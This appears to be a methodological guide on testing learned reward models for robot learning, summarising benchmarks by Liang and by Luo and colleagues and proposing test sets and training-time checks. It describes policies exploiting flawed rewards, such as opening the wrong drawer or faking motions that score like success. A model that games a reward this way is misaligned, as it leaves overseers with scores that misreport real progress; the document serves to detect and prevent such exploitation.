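*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* compares reward models with a clock on 2,454 trajectories from five text environments, including household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. The clock gives every trajectory the score $t/T$. Each task has one successful trajectory and one failed one. The successful trajectory follows an expert, and its true reward also rises as $t/T$, except at up to three random actions, which keep the environment's own reward. The failed trajectory comes from a random policy, and its true reward is 0 throughout.

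The error measure is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is now the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between predicted and true rewards. It is 0 for perfect agreement, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect disagreement. A failure can't be scored by itself, because its true reward is always 0 and correlation with a constant is undefined. If each success is combined with its failure, a clock gets about 0.53 on long trajectories. This is close to the reported 0.540, which suggests that the evaluation combined them.

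| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| VLWM-critic, an existing reward model trained on other data | 0.738 |
| Clock | 0.540 |
| Five models, each trained on one environment | 0.476 to 0.597 |
| Best prompted language model | 0.322 |
| StateFactory | 0.297 |
| Model trained on all five environments | 0.282 |

StateFactory, the paper's own method, uses a language model to list the objects in a scene with their attributes, then scores how closely they match the goal. Its error is 45% lower than the clock's, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.82, compared with 0.42 for the clock.

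The models trained on one environment did much worse in others. Each was tested on four environments it had not trained on, and its error was higher than the clock's in 16 of these 20 cases. A designer who reuses a reward model on a new kind of task should therefore include a clock in the comparison.

The benchmark has two weaknesses as a test for shortcuts. Its failures consist of random actions, which are easy to tell from an expert's, and its true rewards on successes are themselves based on elapsed time.

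### Testing models on real robot failures

Liang and colleagues built a harder test from 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five types of robot. For each task, they specified which conditions earn credit and when that credit is lost. If an object has to stay in place, the robot loses the credit for it by removing it, but it keeps the credit for a required action after moving on. Annotators marked when each condition was met or lost, and a program turned the marks into a task-state score over time.

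In one video, a robot puts books back on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over, so the task state drops to zero. Of the nine models' plotted scores, five dropped to 0.05 or below, while two ended higher than before the accident.

The full comparison covered 27 models: 19 specialised reward models, seven general vision-language models, and one model that chooses among fixed answers. They were trained in many different ways. The comparison did not include the 2016 penalty.

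To test whether the models' scores follow elapsed time, Liang and colleagues took the 131 attempts in which the task state fell at some point or ended short of completion, and calculated how strongly each model's scores correlated with elapsed time and with the task state. For 17 of the 27 models, the scores correlated more strongly with time on most attempts. This was true of 75% of attempts for Robometer, about 70% for RoboReward and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

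However, the median difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every model, probably because time and task state rise together for much of an attempt, even a failed one. Most of the models' outputs correlate slightly more with elapsed time than with task state, but the experiment doesn't show that they are unaffected by the task.

A more direct test is whether the score falls when the task goes backwards. The task state changed in 17,381 one-second intervals and fell in 1,702 of them, or 9.8%. For some of the models, the table shows how well they detected these falls and how strongly their scores correlated with time in successful attempts. Liang and colleagues use the Pearson correlation here, which would be 0.92 instead of 0.9 for the five scores above.

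| Model | Correlation with time | Share of real falls detected | Share of predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.00 | 0% | None predicted |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given the whole video | 0.93 | 24% | 70% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 0.90 | 24% | 74% |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward | 0.81 | 4% | 21% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, smaller version | 0.60 | 52% | 16% |

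RoboReward has a high correlation with time but misses 96% of the falls. Robo-Dopamine 2.0 has the lowest correlation in the table and detects the most falls, but about five in six of the falls it predicts are false alarms. Predicting falls at random would be right 9.8% of the time. A designer therefore has to look at both of the last two columns.

Other tests used failures that resemble success, in which the robot either made the right motion without the required effect or broke a condition of the task, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues measured the share of 34 such failures whose final score reached the median for completed attempts at the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 9% for Robometer, 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B. It would be 100% for a clock, which gives every attempt the same final score. In one of these videos, a robot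 goes through the motion of watering a plant without watering it, and six of the nine plotted models kept or raised their scores.

In the 66 intervals where the robot lost something it had already achieved, Robometer predicted a fall in 55%, VLAC-Cut in 15% and RoboReward in none. These intervals come from only seven attempts, too few to rank the models reliably.

Robometer did comparatively well on the last two tests, yet policies trained on it learned to open the wrong drawer. Liang and colleagues didn't train policies on the scores, so it is unknown how well their tests predict whether a policy will exploit a reward.

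The right test also depends on how the designer will use the score. When Liang and colleagues kept the 10% of attempts that RoboReward scored highest, 93% of them were fully completed, compared with 47% of a random selection. A score that almost never falls can therefore be good enough for choosing recordings, even if it is unsuitable as a step-by-step reward.

### Building a test set

A designer can build a smaller test set for a single task. The groups below cover the failures described so far, but no study has tested this exact set. The expected behaviour applies to a score meant to measure progress, before the designer converts it into a reward.

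| Recordings | What a sound score does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out successes at different speeds | Gives similar scores at the same stage of the task | A half-open door scores differently for a slow expert and a quick one |
| Stalls | Stays level | Rises while nothing is achieved |
| Faked motions | Stays well below the score of a real success | Ends close to a real success |
| Undone work | Falls when the achievement is lost | Stays high or keeps rising |
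| Recoveries | Falls, then returns to its earlier level when the earlier state is restored | Ends above that level or stays low |
| Valid routes unlike the expert's | Ends about as high as for the expert | Ends well below the expert, or even below the faked motions |

Two edits to recordings of successful attempts can reveal a learned reward that only tracks elapsed time. The designer can cut a recording in half and score the first half as if it were complete. A reward based on the fraction of time elapsed will reach 1 at the cut. The designer can also insert 100 copies of frame 50 into a 100-frame recording. The same reward will rise from 0.25 to 0.75 during the repeated frames, although the image does not change.

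These edits can't expose shortcuts in a network that scores each state separately, like the cost network in *Guided Cost Learning*, because it always gives the same state the same score. Such a network is more likely to rely on features of the state, such as the arm's position. The tests should therefore include real stalls in which the arm keeps moving, such as repeated failed grasps.

To test the reward on faked motions, an operator can repeat the demonstration with the gripper just clear of the handle, then perform the correct motion on the wrong object. A useful measure is the share of fakes that reach the median score of real successes, as in the survey. Even if none of 20 fakes reaches that score, the true share could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. TimeRewarder ran this kind of test on window opening, but with only one failed attempt.

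**Undone work.** To test whether the score falls when progress is lost, the designer can record the robot opening the door and letting it fall shut, or putting the plate in the rack and taking it out again. In some recordings, a person should undo the work while the arm stays still, so that the arm's movement can't reveal the loss. The designer then compares how often the score falls during these losses and during ordinary progress. If it falls in a quarter of ordinary intervals, detecting a quarter of the losses is no better than chance.

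**Recoveries.** Suppose the score is 0.5 when the robot holds a cup, 0.3 after it drops the cup and 0.6 when it holds the cup in the same place again. If the reward is the change in the score, each drop and recovery earns a net 0.1, so the policy can increase its total reward by repeating them. This error can occur only if the score uses earlier frames, not just the current state.

The reward can be tested on other valid routes to the goal, such as using the robot's other arm, a different grasp or an approach from the other side. Scoring these too low is often less serious than giving a high score to a failed motion that imitates success, since the policy may still learn the expert's route. But if the imitation scores higher than a valid alternative, the reward ranks failure above success.

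All recordings should come from the cameras that training will use. Liang and colleagues found that 24 of 26 models were worse at detecting the direction of change when the camera didn't fully show the decisive part of the scene. None of the models could report that it lacked the evidence to judge. For one successful attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera.

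Every test needs two baselines, a score based only on elapsed time and one based only on the arm's position. If the learned reward doesn't beat both on examples of faked and undone work, its correlation with time is irrelevant. The designer should also convert the scores into the rewards that training will use and compare the totals, since even a sound score can reward waiting after this conversion.

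### Grouping the policy's own failures

Staged recordings may not include the mistakes that the initial policy makes, so the designer should also score a few hundred of its attempts. The designer should check accuracy on each type of failure, because an overall figure can hide poor accuracy on one type. Luo and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the drawer task, Robometer achieved 0.85 across all failures but only 0.54 against failures that opened the wrong drawer.

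The overall figure is a weighted average,

$$A = \lambda A_W + (1-\lambda)A_N,$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that open the wrong drawer, $A_W$ is the figure for those failures and $A_N$ the figure for all others. The wrong drawer accounted for about 17% of failures, so $A_N$ must have been about 0.91. Most of the other failures made little progress, and these easy cases raised the overall figure.

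The designer should therefore group failures by type and look for any type that earns a higher average reward than the attempts it could replace, since training is likely to make those failures more common. Luo and colleagues report that this check predicted correctly in all nine studies where they ran it.

To test what the reward was responding to, they also redrew the simulated images of each attempt with every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting position. If the score drops, the original score depended on moving the wrong object. Training on scores from the redrawn images raised success by 14.1 percentage points. It raised wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, far less than training on the original reward did.

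### Checks during policy training

As the policy learns, it reaches states that the earlier tests may not have covered, so the designer should run the current policy at regular intervals from the same starting positions and record each attempt's learned return and whether it succeeded. The judgement of success has to be independent of the reward. It can come from a sensor on the door, the simulator's internal state, or a person who doesn't see the scores.

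The table shows invented numbers for a policy whose learned return keeps rising after its success rate has started to fall.

| Training round (invented data) | Average learned return | Successes in 50 attempts | Successes among the ten highest-scoring attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 21 | 9 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 27 | 8 |
| 30 | 0.71 | 25 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.83 | 14 | 1 |

The drop from 27 to 25 successes could easily be chance. But at round 30, six of the ten highest-scoring attempts are failures, and watching them may show how the policy scores well without succeeding. By round 40, the drop in success is too large to dismiss as chance. The designer should stop training, go back to the policy from round 20 and correct the reward before continuing.

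The highest-scoring attempts deserve the closest look because training makes similar behaviour more common. A random sample of the rest is still useful because it can reveal valid solutions that the reward scored low.

Return and success don't always diverge so visibly. In the drawer experiments, success rose along with wrong-drawer failures, so the designer also has to count each type of failure. Counting failures still misses successful attempts with side effects, so Luo and colleagues counted every attempt that opened the wrong drawer further, whether or not the robot also completed the task. The share of such attempts rose by 15.7 percentage points after training on Robometer and by 5.0 after training on true task completion.

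Testing from the same starting positions before and after training shows how the outcome of each failed attempt changed. In one set of five training runs on Robometer, Luo and colleagues found that, among attempts that had initially failed in ways other than a wrong-drawer failure, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

It helps to choose the stopping rule before training begins, when there are no encouraging results to defend. A reasonable rule is to stop if the learned return rises over two successive checks while success stays flat or falls, or if one type of failure becomes clearly more common. A single bad attempt among the highest-scoring ones is enough reason to inspect the reward, but not necessarily to stop training.

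### What a passed test can't rule out

Passing all these tests doesn't show that a reward is safe to optimise, because the policy may find states that the tests didn't include. Suppose the reward overrates some behaviour that the initial policy produces once in 1,000 attempts. A test on 500 of the policy's attempts would miss it 61% of the time.

Training can then make the overrated behaviour common. Luo and colleagues' model of training weights each attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the attempt's reward. If the overrated behaviour has a reward of 1, everything else has 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the behaviour grows from 0.1% of attempts to 52%.

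A later policy may also exploit the reward through behaviour that the initial policy never produced. The designer can add recordings of each new exploit to the test set, but after refitting the reward on those recordings, they need new ones to check whether the correction generalises. The checks during training have to continue as long as the policy is learning, and must be repeated from the start of training for any new policy that uses the same reward.
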